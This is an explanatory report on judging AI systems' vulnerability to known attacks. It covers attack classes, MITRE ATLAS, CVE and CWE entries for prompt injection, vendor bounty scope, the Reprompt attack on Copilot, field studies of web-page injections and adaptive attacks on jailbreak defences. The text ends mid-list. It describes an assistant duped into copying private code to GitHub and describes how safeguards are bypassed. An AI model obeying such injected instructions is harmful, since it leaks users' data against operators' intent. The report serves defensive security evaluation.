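# Using known attacks to judge whether an AI system is vulnerable and to set its security requirements

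## Basic terms of attack, vulnerability and requirement

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems contain a model, a component whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules written by a programmer. Such systems filter violent images, unlock phones, write code and act for their users in email and on the web. People attack them as they attack other software, and some of the attacks exploit the model itself. Researchers call the study of those attacks adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted between 2021 and July 2024.

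People who have to secure an AI system usually start from known attacks, meaning methods that somebody has described and shown to work on at least one system. They judge whether their system is vulnerable to each one and write down what it must withstand. They often have little else to start from. Vassilev and colleagues note that nobody has a general proof of security for the learning algorithms in wide use, and developers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice. An attack that nobody had described, or that the evaluator did not know of, can later overturn the judgement.

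### The terms on one example

The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* uses a social site for sharing images as its running example. The site's operators want to keep out images that depict or call for violence. An image classifier screens for violent pictures, and a language model checks any text inside an image. The terms apply to the site as follows (the figures are invented).

| Term | Meaning | On the image site |
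|---|---|---|
| Security policy | The rules, written or taken for granted, on who may do what with a system and its data | Nobody may publish calls for violence; only the owner and the moderators may delete a post |
| Threat | A possible attacker action that could harm something the system's owner wants to protect | A user could alter a violent image so that the filter lets it through |
| Weakness | A general type of flaw | Image classifiers can change their verdict after alterations that a person hardly notices |
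| Vulnerability | A condition or behaviour of a system that lets someone violate its security policy | This site's filter passes such altered images, and the site publishes whatever the filter passes |
| Attack | An attempt to carry out a threat, or the method behind it | A user uploads an altered image |
| Threat model | A statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources | The attacker wants a violent image published, has an ordinary account, cannot inspect the filter and can upload 100 images a day |
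| Security requirement | A checkable statement of what a system must prevent, withstand or limit, under a stated threat model | Against that attacker, the filter lets through at most 1 in 100 violent test images |

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) takes its definition of vulnerability from the CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for reports of software flaws. Under this definition, whether a weakness is a vulnerability depends partly on the security policy. A weakness in an image classifier is probably not a vulnerability when a hobbyist uses the classifier to sort holiday photographs, because no policy forbids a badly sorted photograph. The system's surroundings also matter. Spring and colleagues point out that stickers on stop signs posed no problem for machine learning until self-driving cars began to read the signs.

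Security staff catalogue weaknesses and vulnerabilities separately. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of flaw, such as the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives identifiers to published flaws in particular products. The image site's weakness is listed as CWE-1039, which covers recognition systems that cope badly with adversarial changes to their input.

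Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) argue in *SoK* that a system is secure only against the attacker goals and capabilities its designers had in mind, which make up its threat model. The term "threat model" has two uses, which can cause misunderstanding. Machine learning researchers use it for an assumption they declare, for instance that the attacker may change each pixel only slightly. Operational security staff use it for findings about what attackers can do or have done. Spring and colleagues doubt that the declared assumptions fit practice well, since an attacker who can write to a file can usually change all of it and has little reason to stop at a small change.

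Security requirements mostly concern confidentiality (who may read something), integrity (who may create or change it) and availability (whether the system stays usable). For the image site, *Security and Privacy* suggests requiring that nobody can extract violent training pictures from the model and that hidden text in an image cannot make the language model delete accounts. The chapter warns that some such properties may be unrealistic for a learned model. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, likewise offers no guarantee against all possible attacks. A usable requirement names an attacker and a limit, because nobody could check or meet a requirement that the filter "resist attacks".

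### The main classes of attack

Evasion alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. Given an input x, such as a violent image, the attacker looks for a small change δ such that f(x + δ) = o, where f is the model and o is the output the attacker wants. These altered inputs, called adversarial examples, exist because a model learns only an approximation of the true boundary between violent and harmless images. An attacker who has the model's internals can calculate which small changes will shift the output most. An attacker who sees only confidence scores can try small changes and keep those that bring the output closer to o.

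Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker alters training data, or a pre-trained component that the developer builds on, and so makes the resulting model misbehave. Somebody who wants a rival's picture removed from the image site could upload similar pictures and report them as violent, hoping that the next version of the filter will catch the rival's too. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay less than 24 hours after release because Tay learned from its conversations and users had fed it antisemitic material. Some poisoned models contain a backdoor, meaning that they behave normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose.

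Confidentiality attacks extract training data, model parameters or hidden instructions. Model extraction reconstructs a model, or a working equivalent, from its answers to queries. Prompt extraction obtains the system prompt, the standing instructions an application's developer places before the user's text. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues classify all of these as privacy attacks, while CEN-CENELEC uses the term "confidentiality attack".

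In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in content that a language model reads, so that the model acts against the intent of its user or operator. This is possible because the model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one body of text. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in a web page or document that the system processes later, and the user may never see them.

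In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets the model to produce output that its developer has forbidden. For example, the user can ask the model to play a role, or write the request in an encoding or a less common language that the model understands but its safety training did not cover. Jailbreaking overlaps with direct prompt injection, since a user can jailbreak a model by injecting text that overrides the system prompt.

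### Four questions in one

"Is this system vulnerable to that attack?" needs four answers, and only four yeses make a vulnerability:

1. Does the attacker have the access that the attack needs?
2. Does the system have the weakness that the attack exploits?
3. Does the attack succeed on this system?
4. Does success breach a security policy?

Attacks require different kinds of access. In the scheme of Vassilev and colleagues, evasion requires control over inputs to the finished model, data poisoning requires control over some of the training data, and model extraction requires only the ability to send queries. Indirect prompt injection requires control over something that the system will read, so an outsider has nowhere to put the instructions if an assistant reads only a company's own locked archive. Attacks also differ in the knowledge they assume, from full knowledge of the model in white-box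 attacks to little or none in black-box attacks. A judgment that attackers lack the necessary access may not stay true, because an attacker who extracts a model through queries can then attack the copy with full knowledge of it, and attacks developed on models with public parameters sometimes work on closed ones.

A weakness is often so common that finding it does little to distinguish one system from another. In 2020 the CERT Coordination Center published a note stating that classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, are open to arbitrary misclassification, which covers a vast number of systems. When Spring and colleagues considered, as a thought experiment, whether such a flaw should have a CVE identifier, several of the centre's analysts preferred to call it a weakness, partly because attackers can feed inputs to some models more easily than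 to others. To judge whether a particular system is vulnerable, an evaluator has to try the attack on it.

Organisations openly disagree on policy, for example on the extraction of system prompts. Microsoft's severity classification for AI flaws leaves it out of scope, whatever the prompt contains. Google (2023) accepted reports of it only where the prompt held sensitive information. The European draft lists system prompts among the things that a confidentiality attack can expose. Policy on jailbreaks also varies. OpenAI (2026) excludes them from its public safety bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but runs private campaigns on particular harms such as biological risk. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found more agreement on flaws in the wider system, such as access to another customer's data, which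 were eligible in 91% of cases. Attacks on the model, such as poisoning and extraction, were eligible in over 80%. Bounty rules are only a rough guide to a company's security policy, since a company may handle a problem through another channel, as Google did with jailbreaks.

### Membership inference on public data

Membership inference shows how far the four answers can come apart. The attacker holds a record and wants to know whether it was in a model's training data. One of the most widely used methods relies on the fact that training lowers the model's error, or loss, on the training records. The attacker measures the loss ℓ on a record with input x and correct answer y, and concludes that the record was in the training data if

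ℓ(f(x), y) < τ,

where the threshold τ is the average loss on training examples. Costlier methods train substitute models, some with a given record and some without it, and compare their behaviour with that of the target.

Suppose that the target was trained only on public web pages. Anyone can query it, so the attacker has access. Its weakness is that it fits its training pages more closely than other pages, and the attack reliably tells the two groups apart. The attacker learns only which public pages were in the training data. Unless the developer treats that selection as secret, this breaches no policy, so there is no vulnerability even though the attack works. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of records from patients in a study of a rare disease. Learning that a person's record was in that training data reveals their diagnosis, even though the attack and its success rate may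 be the same as for the public pages.

Microsoft (2023) classes membership inference as a flaw that lets an attacker infer information rather than one that reveals it directly. It rates the flaw Moderate where the training data is confidential and Low where the data is general or public, so it still lists the public case as a flaw. Google's 2023 criteria excluded the extraction of public or nonsensitive training data. In them, Google also used membership inference as another name for extraction, although extraction recovers a record and membership inference only confirms a guess that a record was in the training data. Google has since launched a new reward programme for AI flaws. SecurityWeek reported that its top reward of $20,000 goes to attacks that alter a victim's account or data in a flagship product.

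Microsoft adds the condition that an inference attack counts as successful only if the attacker can reach sufficient confidence. This is sensible because a method that is right 51 times in 100, on an even mix of members and non-members, beats guessing but would reveal little about a particular patient.

### Why a yes is easier for ordinary software

For ordinary software, looking up known flaws can often replace trying the attack. Spring and colleagues give the example of a scanner that finds a web server running Apache version 2.2.31. The scanner looks up that version and finds the published flaw CVE-2017-9788, so the administrator knows to install a later release. This works because every copy of a version contains the same code, so a flaw demonstrated on one copy is present in the others. A machine's configuration may block the attacker's route to the flaw, so a match is not conclusive.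 Still, organisations rely on the method so heavily that when US government rules require patches for all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database.

AI systems contain plenty of ordinary code, and known flaws in that code can be looked up as usual. For example, a memory flaw in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, has a CVE identifier. Flaws in the learned component are harder to identify because they are wrong answers on some inputs rather than faulty lines of code, and every model gives some wrong answers. Spring and colleagues suggest that an acceptable rate of false alarms or misses could serve as the security policy, which an attacker would violate by supplying inputs that are otherwise rare. Retraining changes which inputs the model gets wrong, so a test result may not hold for a retrained model, even if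 the product name stays the same. Vendors also seldom disclose which model or algorithm a product contains.

For these reasons, Spring and colleagues thought in 2020 that simple scans for such flaws were unlikely. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), some machine-learning flaws receive CVE identifiers, but the existing disclosure system has no precedent for many others. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) finds that there is still no widely accepted standard for categorising AI weaknesses.

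### Success rates, static attacks and adaptive attacks

Evaluators therefore report an attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal within a stated number of attempts. If each attempt on a case succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 2%, that chance rises to about 87% over 100 attempts. But real attempts are seldom independent. An average of 2% can also occur when the attack always succeeds on one case in fifty and never on the rest. Repeating the attack on the same case would then not help, and success would depend on which case the attacker chose.

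Someone still has to decide how often an attack must succeed for a system to count as vulnerable. OpenAI's safety bounty requires that text which hijacks a user's AI agent, a system that takes actions on the user's behalf, work at least 50% of the time. This gives the company's staff a clear test, but it would be a poor definition of safety, because an attacker who can send the same text to thousands of people will still hijack many agents at a much lower success rate.

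The result also depends on how hard the attacker tries. In a static attack, the attacker prepares everything in advance and changes nothing in response to the system under test. For example, they might replay a stored collection of altered pictures against the image site's filter. Vassilev and colleagues use "adaptive" in two senses. A defence-aware attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design the attack. If they know that the site blurs each image slightly before classifying it, they choose alterations that survive the blur. An iterative attacker revises the attack after each attempt, for example by changing a rejected picture and uploading it again. An attacker may do both. Since anyone able to adapt can also replay the stored collection, the static success rate is at best a lower limit on what an adaptive attacker with the same access and enough attempts would achieve.

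## Evidence from attack catalogues, incident reports and surveys

Evaluators take most of the attacks they try from catalogues, incident reports and research papers, which record what worked and on which system. Such a record proves that the attack succeeded at least once, under particular conditions. How much it proves about another system depends on what the two systems have in common. If both run the same version of a program, or the same model with the same parameters, the attack will probably work on both unless something around the program or model blocks it. If they share only a general weakness, the record is just a reason to test the second system.

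### MITRE ATLAS

The best-known catalogue of attacks on AI is ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). MITRE, the US non-profit that also maintains the CWE list, modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of intrusions into ordinary computer networks. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, it began as a matrix of attacks that MITRE drew up with Microsoft in 2020 and relaunched as ATLAS a year later.

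ATLAS has four main kinds of entry. A tactic is an attacker's aim at some stage of an attack, such as getting into the system or taking data out of it. A technique is a method of achieving that aim, such as poisoning the training data. Mitigations are countermeasures, and case studies describe particular attacks as sequences of techniques. Most of the tactics come from ATT&CK, because an attacker who moves through a company's network towards an AI system behaves much like any other intruder. Two tactics, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, exist only in ATLAS. The first covers the ways of reaching a model, from sending it queries to holding its parameters. The second covers preparation, such as training a substitute model on which to develop an evasion.

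MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is growing quickly. In September 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. The May 2026 release lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026), and CyberDefenders counts 57 case studies in it. EC-Council, a training body, puts the number of mitigations at 35. This growth is a poor measure of attacker activity, because much of it comes from a project by MITRE and 16 companies to extend the catalogue. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit that project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE now publishes a release every month, so an assessment that relies on ATLAS should name the release.

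Since September 2025 MITRE has also graded each technique by the evidence for its use. Users can filter the matrix by these maturity levels.

| Maturity level | Evidence that MITRE requires | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Somebody has shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting | Whether it works on a realistic system |
| Demonstrated | A red-team exercise or demonstration has shown that it is effective on a realistic AI-enabled system | Whether real attackers use it |
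| Realized | A threat actor has used it in a real-world incident | How often attackers use it, and on which other systems it works |

The levels help an evaluator decide what to test first, but they describe techniques, not particular systems. A technique counts as "realized" after a single incident anywhere, even if the system under assessment gives attackers no way to use it. A technique that only academics have tried may still work on that system, and attackers can learn it from the published papers.

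The case studies need similar care. CyberDefenders describes them as real attacks on real systems, yet one of its main examples is an exercise by Microsoft's red team. The team queried an internal model that allocated cloud resources until it could build a working copy. It then found inputs that the copy handled wrongly and used them to make the original model approve requests it should have refused. The exercise shows that extraction can be used to prepare an evasion attack on a production system, but not how often outsiders attempt this. The Tay case, also in ATLAS, does involve outsiders, who needed no technical skill.

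MITRE also uses the catalogue to compare incidents. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE staff mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to ATLAS techniques and drew the flow of each attack. They were looking for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking a chokepoint stops several attacks at once, including some whose other steps nobody has recorded yet.

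The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues (current edition AI 100-2 E2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge and by the stage of learning they target, and it reviews the research on each class. An evaluator can write a threat model in its terms and then look in ATLAS for techniques and cases that fit. The two use separate numbering. *Prompt Injection*, a cross-reference of such schemes, lists prompt injection as AML.T0051 in ATLAS, NISTAML.018 in the NIST taxonomy and CWE-1427 in the Common Weakness Enumeration.

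### Spring and colleagues' thought experiment

CVE entries are the records that transfer best, because they name a product and the affected versions. Spring and colleagues asked in 2020 what would happen if flaws in machine learning received such entries too. They worked through the six stages of vulnerability management twice, once with an identifier for a learning algorithm and once with an identifier for a trained model. For the algorithm, they used the CERT Coordination Center's note on gradient descent. For the model, they imagined an entry called "CVE-tee", based on a real experiment in which researchers printed a pattern on a T-shirt that hid its wearer from two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2.

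| Stage | Identifier for a learning algorithm | Identifier for a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers work as before; one identifier covers every system that uses the algorithm | Every released model has open identifiers, because in 2020 an attacker who knew a model's defences could defeat any of them |
| Report intake | The flaw gets the highest possible severity score | Scores are also critical, and far more reports arrive, because one algorithm produces many models |
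| Analysis | Staff seldom know which products use the algorithm, and nobody knows how to remove the flaw | Staff have a definite object to study, though a full repair is still out of reach |
| Coordination | Nobody owns the algorithm, so there is no vendor to notify | No list shows which products contain the model; researchers may stop sharing models if an identifier looks like a black mark |
| Disclosure | Machine learning researchers publish without warning, while security staff expect them to give vendors time for a fix | The same conflict arises |
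| Response | System owners get only general advice | Owners get advice that fits the use, such as infrared cameras, which a printed pattern is less likely to fool |

The severity score shows why an entry for an algorithm would be so uninformative about a particular system. The usual scoring scheme, CVSS, rates the reasonable worst case. For an algorithm, that could be a model that steers a car and that an attacker can reach over a network without an account or any action by a user. This case scores 10.0 out of 10, even if no confidential data is at risk. The same score would apply to a program using the same algorithm to sort holiday photographs. Spring and colleagues suspect that the scoring scheme is at fault, since people already complain that it fits medical devices and industrial control systems badly.

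An identifier for a trained model would be more useful to evaluators because it would name something they can download and test. The T-shirt pattern should work on every identical copy of the model, but nearly identical copies are harder to classify. Programmers have reimplemented Faster R-CNN in several frameworks, and someone would have to decide which versions count as the same product. CVE-2019-8760 may be a precedent for such an identifier. It concerns Apple's Face ID, and Apple says it fixed the flaw by improving the machine learning models.

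Spring and colleagues make no final recommendation. They expected identifiers for trained models to add no more than several hundred entries a year, compared with roughly 20,000 in 2019. They were more concerned that the entries would stay open for an unknown time. Many organisations require staff to promptly fix every flaw that has an identifier, but these flaws would have no patch to install.

### Prompt injection in the CVE and CWE lists

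The CVE programme and the CWE list have since divided responsibility for prompt injection in a way that resembles what many of the CERT analysts preferred, with the general flaw classed as a weakness. MITRE lists it as *CWE-1427*, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", and allows analysts to use the entry for real vulnerabilities. According to CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, an employee of the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024. The entry places the weakness in the way a product builds its prompts. A companion entry, CWE-1426, covers products that fail to check a generative model's output.

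If an attacker can exploit the weakness in a particular product, that flaw may receive a CVE identifier. GCVE's *CWE 1427* gives the example of CVE-2024-3303 in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a record where developers discuss bugs and tasks. The entry lists the affected versions, from 16.0 up to the fixed releases 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. As with the web server in the earlier example, an administrator can use the version number to check whether an installation is affected, without knowing anything about language models.

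This works because the identifier is assigned to the application. Minutes of the CVE Board record that the programme's AI working group saw most problems in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The group had drafted a playbook on when flaws such as prompt injection should receive identifiers, but Board members still wanted more precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. According to CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026), the people who would apply that guidance reported a sharp rise in workload.

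The lack of a CVE entry for a language model should not reassure an evaluator. The model may readily follow injected instructions and still have no entry, because nobody has yet tied that behaviour to a breach in a named product.

### Which model behaviours vendors accept

Vendors' policies determine which reports reach the public record. Of the 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI flaws. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of the 14 policies that mentioned it, jailbreaking in 3 of 11 and hallucination in 1 of 7. These counts are so small that one company changing its policy would noticeably shift the proportions.

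The study classes nine vendors, including Microsoft and Google, as active supporters of AI reports. Microsoft accepts reports of adversarial perturbation, which it defines as input that makes a model produce a deterministic but highly unexpected output. Google accepts reports of model extraction because a model's architecture and weights are often sensitive intellectual property. It excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and preventing it completely may be infeasible.

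An evaluator should treat those two reasons differently. A vendor that excludes jailbreaks because they stay within one session is making a judgement about harm, which could be wrong for a product whose output reaches other people. If the vendor instead says that a fix is infeasible, that implies the attack will go on working. Across all vendors, eight excluded reports that showed no demonstrable impact, five excluded reports because the results could not be reproduced, and two did so because no patch was possible. An attack that a vendor calls "out of scope" may therefore succeed often.

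### The Reprompt attack on Microsoft Copilot

In January 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant that it named Reprompt. As The Hacker News describes it, the attacker sends the victim a link to a genuine Microsoft address and needs only one click. The attack has three parts:

- The link itself contains an instruction, which Copilot takes as if the user had typed it.
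- The instruction asks for each action twice, because Copilot's safeguard against leaking data applied only to the initial request.
- Copilot then fetches further instructions from the attacker's server, which can ask for new data on the basis of earlier answers, even after the victim has closed the chat.

The flaw exposed consumers who used Copilot but not enterprise customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, even though the two products share a brand name. Microsoft had fixed it by the time of the report, and anyone who replayed the attack after the fix should have seen it fail on both products.

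The enterprise customers could not conclude that they were safe from prompt injection. Only months earlier, researchers had found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot itself. Many vendors' products have the same underlying weakness. The Hacker News lists prompt injection flaws that researchers disclosed at about the same time in ChatGPT, Claude for Excel, Slack AI and Google's Gemini Enterprise, where an attacker could plant instructions in a shared document, an email or a calendar invitation.

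Only Reprompt's design and preconditions transfer to other assistants. Someone assessing another assistant can test whether a link can fill in the user's prompt, whether the safeguards inspect every request or only the first, and whether the assistant will take further instructions from an outside server. The results will hold for that product regardless of what happened to Copilot.

Many records lack the detail for this. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, finds that people still document prompt injections mostly as exact strings of text. A string is of little use for judging other systems, because an attacker can word the same instruction in countless ways. It would also be an incomplete record of Reprompt, where the instructions that select the data arrive later from the attacker's server. McHugh proposes describing each attack by seven components: carrier, delivery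 vector, concealment, context-break, privilege escalation, payload and return channel. In Reprompt, the delivery vector would be the link, and the return channel would be the connection to the attacker's server.

Incident reports on AI agents may leave out the origin of the breach. For example, an instruction planted in an agent's memory may take effect long after the page or email that carried it is gone. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that reports also document what an agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tasks it delegated, and how multiple agents communicated.

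### What surveys and field studies show

For years, researchers have worried about different attacks than practitioners have. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, examined 100 phishing pages that a commercial detector had difficulty classifying. The criminals had used simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, and did not need the gradient calculations that most research papers rely on. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 139 practitioners, who reported concerns such as leaks of business information and unreliable decisions. In a later survey of 271 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues found that researchers often assume attackers have more information than they could usually get in practice.

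*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) summarises this older work as showing that most research concerned evasion, while practitioners most feared poisoning and model theft. It also cites interviews by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had heard of none of the common attacks the interviewers named. People are unlikely to recognise an attack they do not know about, so survey results depend on practitioners' awareness as well as on the attacks against their systems.

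Field studies avoid this problem by looking for attacks directly. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of one month's crawl of the public web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. After checking every match to exclude tutorials and news articles, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Searches with two other tools, which cover internet-connected machines, raised the total to 15,387 injections. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

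The largest group of these injections, 8,894, were meant to disrupt any AI system that read the page, usually by telling it to produce nonsense. 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text from automated reuse, and 3,096 were meant to reveal which visitors were bots. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or system prompts. Some injections had more than one purpose. In the main web crawl, site operators had placed about 81% of the injections themselves, often in parts of the page that people never see.

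Khodayari and colleagues also measured how often the injections worked, in 5,200 trials with 13 models summarising web pages. Smaller models that received the page as plain text complied in up to 8% of trials. When the page kept its structure, which shows the model where each piece of text comes from, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are lower limits because the attacks were static, copied unchanged from the web. The search could also undercount injections, since it used phrases from published attacks and would have missed any injection in wholly new wording, as well as any in private emails and documents.

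Security companies have different evidence because they investigate intrusions. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) summarises a report by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. In March 2026, Mandiant responded to intrusions linked to a group that stole AI credentials and proprietary data. The group also used prompt injection against AI coding assistants and security scanners built on language models. In February, researchers had found malicious add-ons for OpenClaw that were disguised as ordinary automation tools.

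In a more elaborate attack, carried out as a test, Mandiant's own red team persuaded a company's internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. The assistant then copied sensitive code to an outside account on GitHub, a site the company's rules allowed. In MITRE's terms, this attack was "demonstrated", while the injections against coding assistants were "realized". The result is still useful to other companies, because an attacker could use the same route with any assistant that can read private code and write to an approved public site.

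Other criminals want only the computing power. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* reports that techniques for gaining access to models made up 16% of the ATLAS techniques that the security company CrowdStrike observed from July 2025 to June 2026. The most common technique for causing harm in that period was cost harvesting, in which attackers deliberately run up the victim's bill for AI services. In one case from May 2026, an attacker with access to a company's cloud account raised the account's permissions and sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes.

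Attackers also target the software around the models. In March 2026, they put malicious code into two versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that relays requests to AI models. According to *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), they collected credentials from thousands of organisations before anyone noticed. The paper also cites an IBM report in which the share of breaches involving an organisation's own AI models rose from 13% to 21% within a year.

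None of these intrusions required the attacker to calculate an adversarial example. An assessment that covered only attacks on the model would have missed the stolen credentials and the altered LiteLLM packages. However, these cases do not show that evasion is rare, because a filter that wrongly passes an altered image produces no alarm, and the operators may never learn of it.

### How the source shapes the record

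Collections of incidents differ on which problems are common, mainly because they draw on different sources. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses 6,639 classified incidents involving language models. About 95% of them come from three databases of software vulnerabilities, and the rest from a database of AI harms and controversies. The collection therefore consists almost entirely of software flaws and data leaks.

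The AI Incident Database relies on submissions from journalists, researchers and users. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* linked 320 of its incidents to 47 vendors and found that most concerned harmful or misleading content. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* counts 5,499 reports in the database as of March 2026, but they cover only 1,366 distinct incidents.

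Attacks make up a small share of the AI incidents that the press reports. *安全なAIモデルを使っても安心できない 攻撃者が狙う「AIの外側」*, published by the Japanese outlet @IT, analysed about 9,900 records from two years of the OECD's AI incident monitor, which collects news reports. The analyst classified about 240 of them (2%) as attacks on AI, and could confirm in only some of those that someone had exploited the flaw and caused damage. Most of the confirmed cases were in the second year, which may reflect more frequent attacks, greater interest from journalists, or both.

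Reporting habits distort all of these collections. Researchers publish attacks that succeed and seldom write up those that fail, so the literature makes attacks look more likely to succeed than they are. Victims may stay silent, for example out of embarrassment or fear of lawsuits. Many never notice the attack because, as @IT points out, a manipulated AI system can keep running normally without any error message. And researchers who find a flaw in a product have no obvious place to report it if the vendor has no reporting channel.

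A simple calculation shows how little an empty catalogue proves. Suppose that an evaluator puts the probability that criminals have successfully used a certain attack on a certain kind of system at p. If they have, there were n incidents, and each had an independent chance r of reaching the catalogue. When the catalogue contains none, the probability becomes

p(1 − r)^n / [p(1 − r)^n + 1 − p].

Suppose the prior probability that a system is vulnerable is p = 30%, and each incident has an r = 10% chance of coming to light. If a vulnerable system would have had one incident, the absence of reports lowers the probability only to 28%. If it would have had 20, the probability falls to 5%. A clean record therefore means more for a product with millions of users, where successful attacks would probably have produced many incidents, than for a tool that one hospital built for itself. The calculation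 assumes that incidents come to light independently. If the attack leaves no trace, none of the 20 victims will report it, and the evaluator's estimate should stay close to 30%.

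## Evidence from attacking the system under test

An evaluator who has learned little from catalogues and incident reports can attack the system directly. They can re-run published attacks, develop attacks for this system, or invite people to break it. Practitioners often call this red-teaming, particularly when the testers can improvise.

| Design | Held fixed | Measured | Cost | What it can show |
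|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running published attacks | The attacks, the tasks and the scoring | The share of stored attacks that succeed | About one run of the system per attack | Whether a listed attack works on this system, and whether that has changed since the last test |
| Adapting attacks to the system | The attacker's goals, access and budget of attempts | The share of cases in which any attempt succeeds | Up to hundreds of runs per case, and staff who understand the defence | Whether the defence survives an attacker who can study and probe it |
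| Inviting people | The scenarios, the rules and what participants can see | Successes per attempt, and the number of scenarios that anyone breaks | Prizes of $20,000 and $40,000 in two recent competitions, plus the organisers' time and the running of the models | Whether people find attacks that programs miss |

### Re-running published attacks

Evaluators who re-run attacks usually take them from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test cases and scoring rules. AgentDojo, a popular benchmark for prompt injection, simulates an assistant that can use a team's Slack channels, an office's email and calendar, a travel service and a bank account. Each case combines a task from the user, such as finding out who is attending a meeting, with a task from the attacker, such as sending an email to a stranger. The evaluator places the attacker's text in something the assistant will read, and a program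 checks which of the two tasks the assistant carried out. Evaluators also record utility, the share of user tasks completed, because an assistant could resist every injection by refusing everything.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that AgentDojo comes only with static attacks, which existing defences quickly beat. To test for jailbreaks, researchers often use HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful output.

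Researchers still test new defences mainly with published attacks. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak filter that compares each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks and with summaries of published methods, then checks the model's answer. On ChatGLM3-6B, one of three models tested, the filter detected 93.9% of jailbreak attempts. It caught every prompt that used either of two well-known role-play templates. It caught between 70% and 77% of prompts produced with PAIR, a method in which a program keeps revising the prompt.

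The filter's store comes from widely used jailbreak datasets, so a high score on published templates mostly confirms that it recognises attacks it has already stored. PAIR is a harder test, but it revises prompts using feedback from the model behind the filter. An attacker adapting to GuardrailAgent would instead revise the prompt until the filter let it through.

The same test was more useful for showing developers which known attacks get past a particular filter. PromptGuard, a small filter from Meta, caught every prompt that used one of the role-play templates but none written in Base64, a standard encoding of data as letters and digits. Llama Guard 4, also from Meta, caught all the Base64 prompts but only 49% of those using the role-play template.

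### Adapting the attack to the defence

Research on image classifiers has shown that a system can score well against fixed attacks and still be vulnerable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed that some published defences only obscured the gradients attackers compute, so the usual attack failed even though adversarial examples still existed. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke more defences by designing an attack for each. Adversarial training held up better when developers computed new attacks throughout training, but only against the kinds of attack they had used.

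Carlini and Tramèr are also among the researchers behind *The Attacker Moves Second*, which applies the lesson to language models. Nasr and colleagues argue that people who build defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection have gone back to weaker tests. They replay old attack prompts, or run a generic attack program with a small budget and no changes to suit the defence. The team therefore took 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero, and attacked each with methods adapted to it. Every attack followed the same loop:

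1. Propose one or more candidate attacks.
2. Score each candidate by trying it on the defended system.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the candidates, or the method that produces them, and start again.

In the terms used earlier, these attacks are iterative, and most are defence-aware as well. The team built one attack from each of four families:

- The gradient attack uses the model's internals to estimate which replacement words would bring it closer to the forbidden output. The standard version makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to optimise an ending of only 20 tokens (word fragments). The team considers such attacks unreliable on language models and used this one against a single defence.
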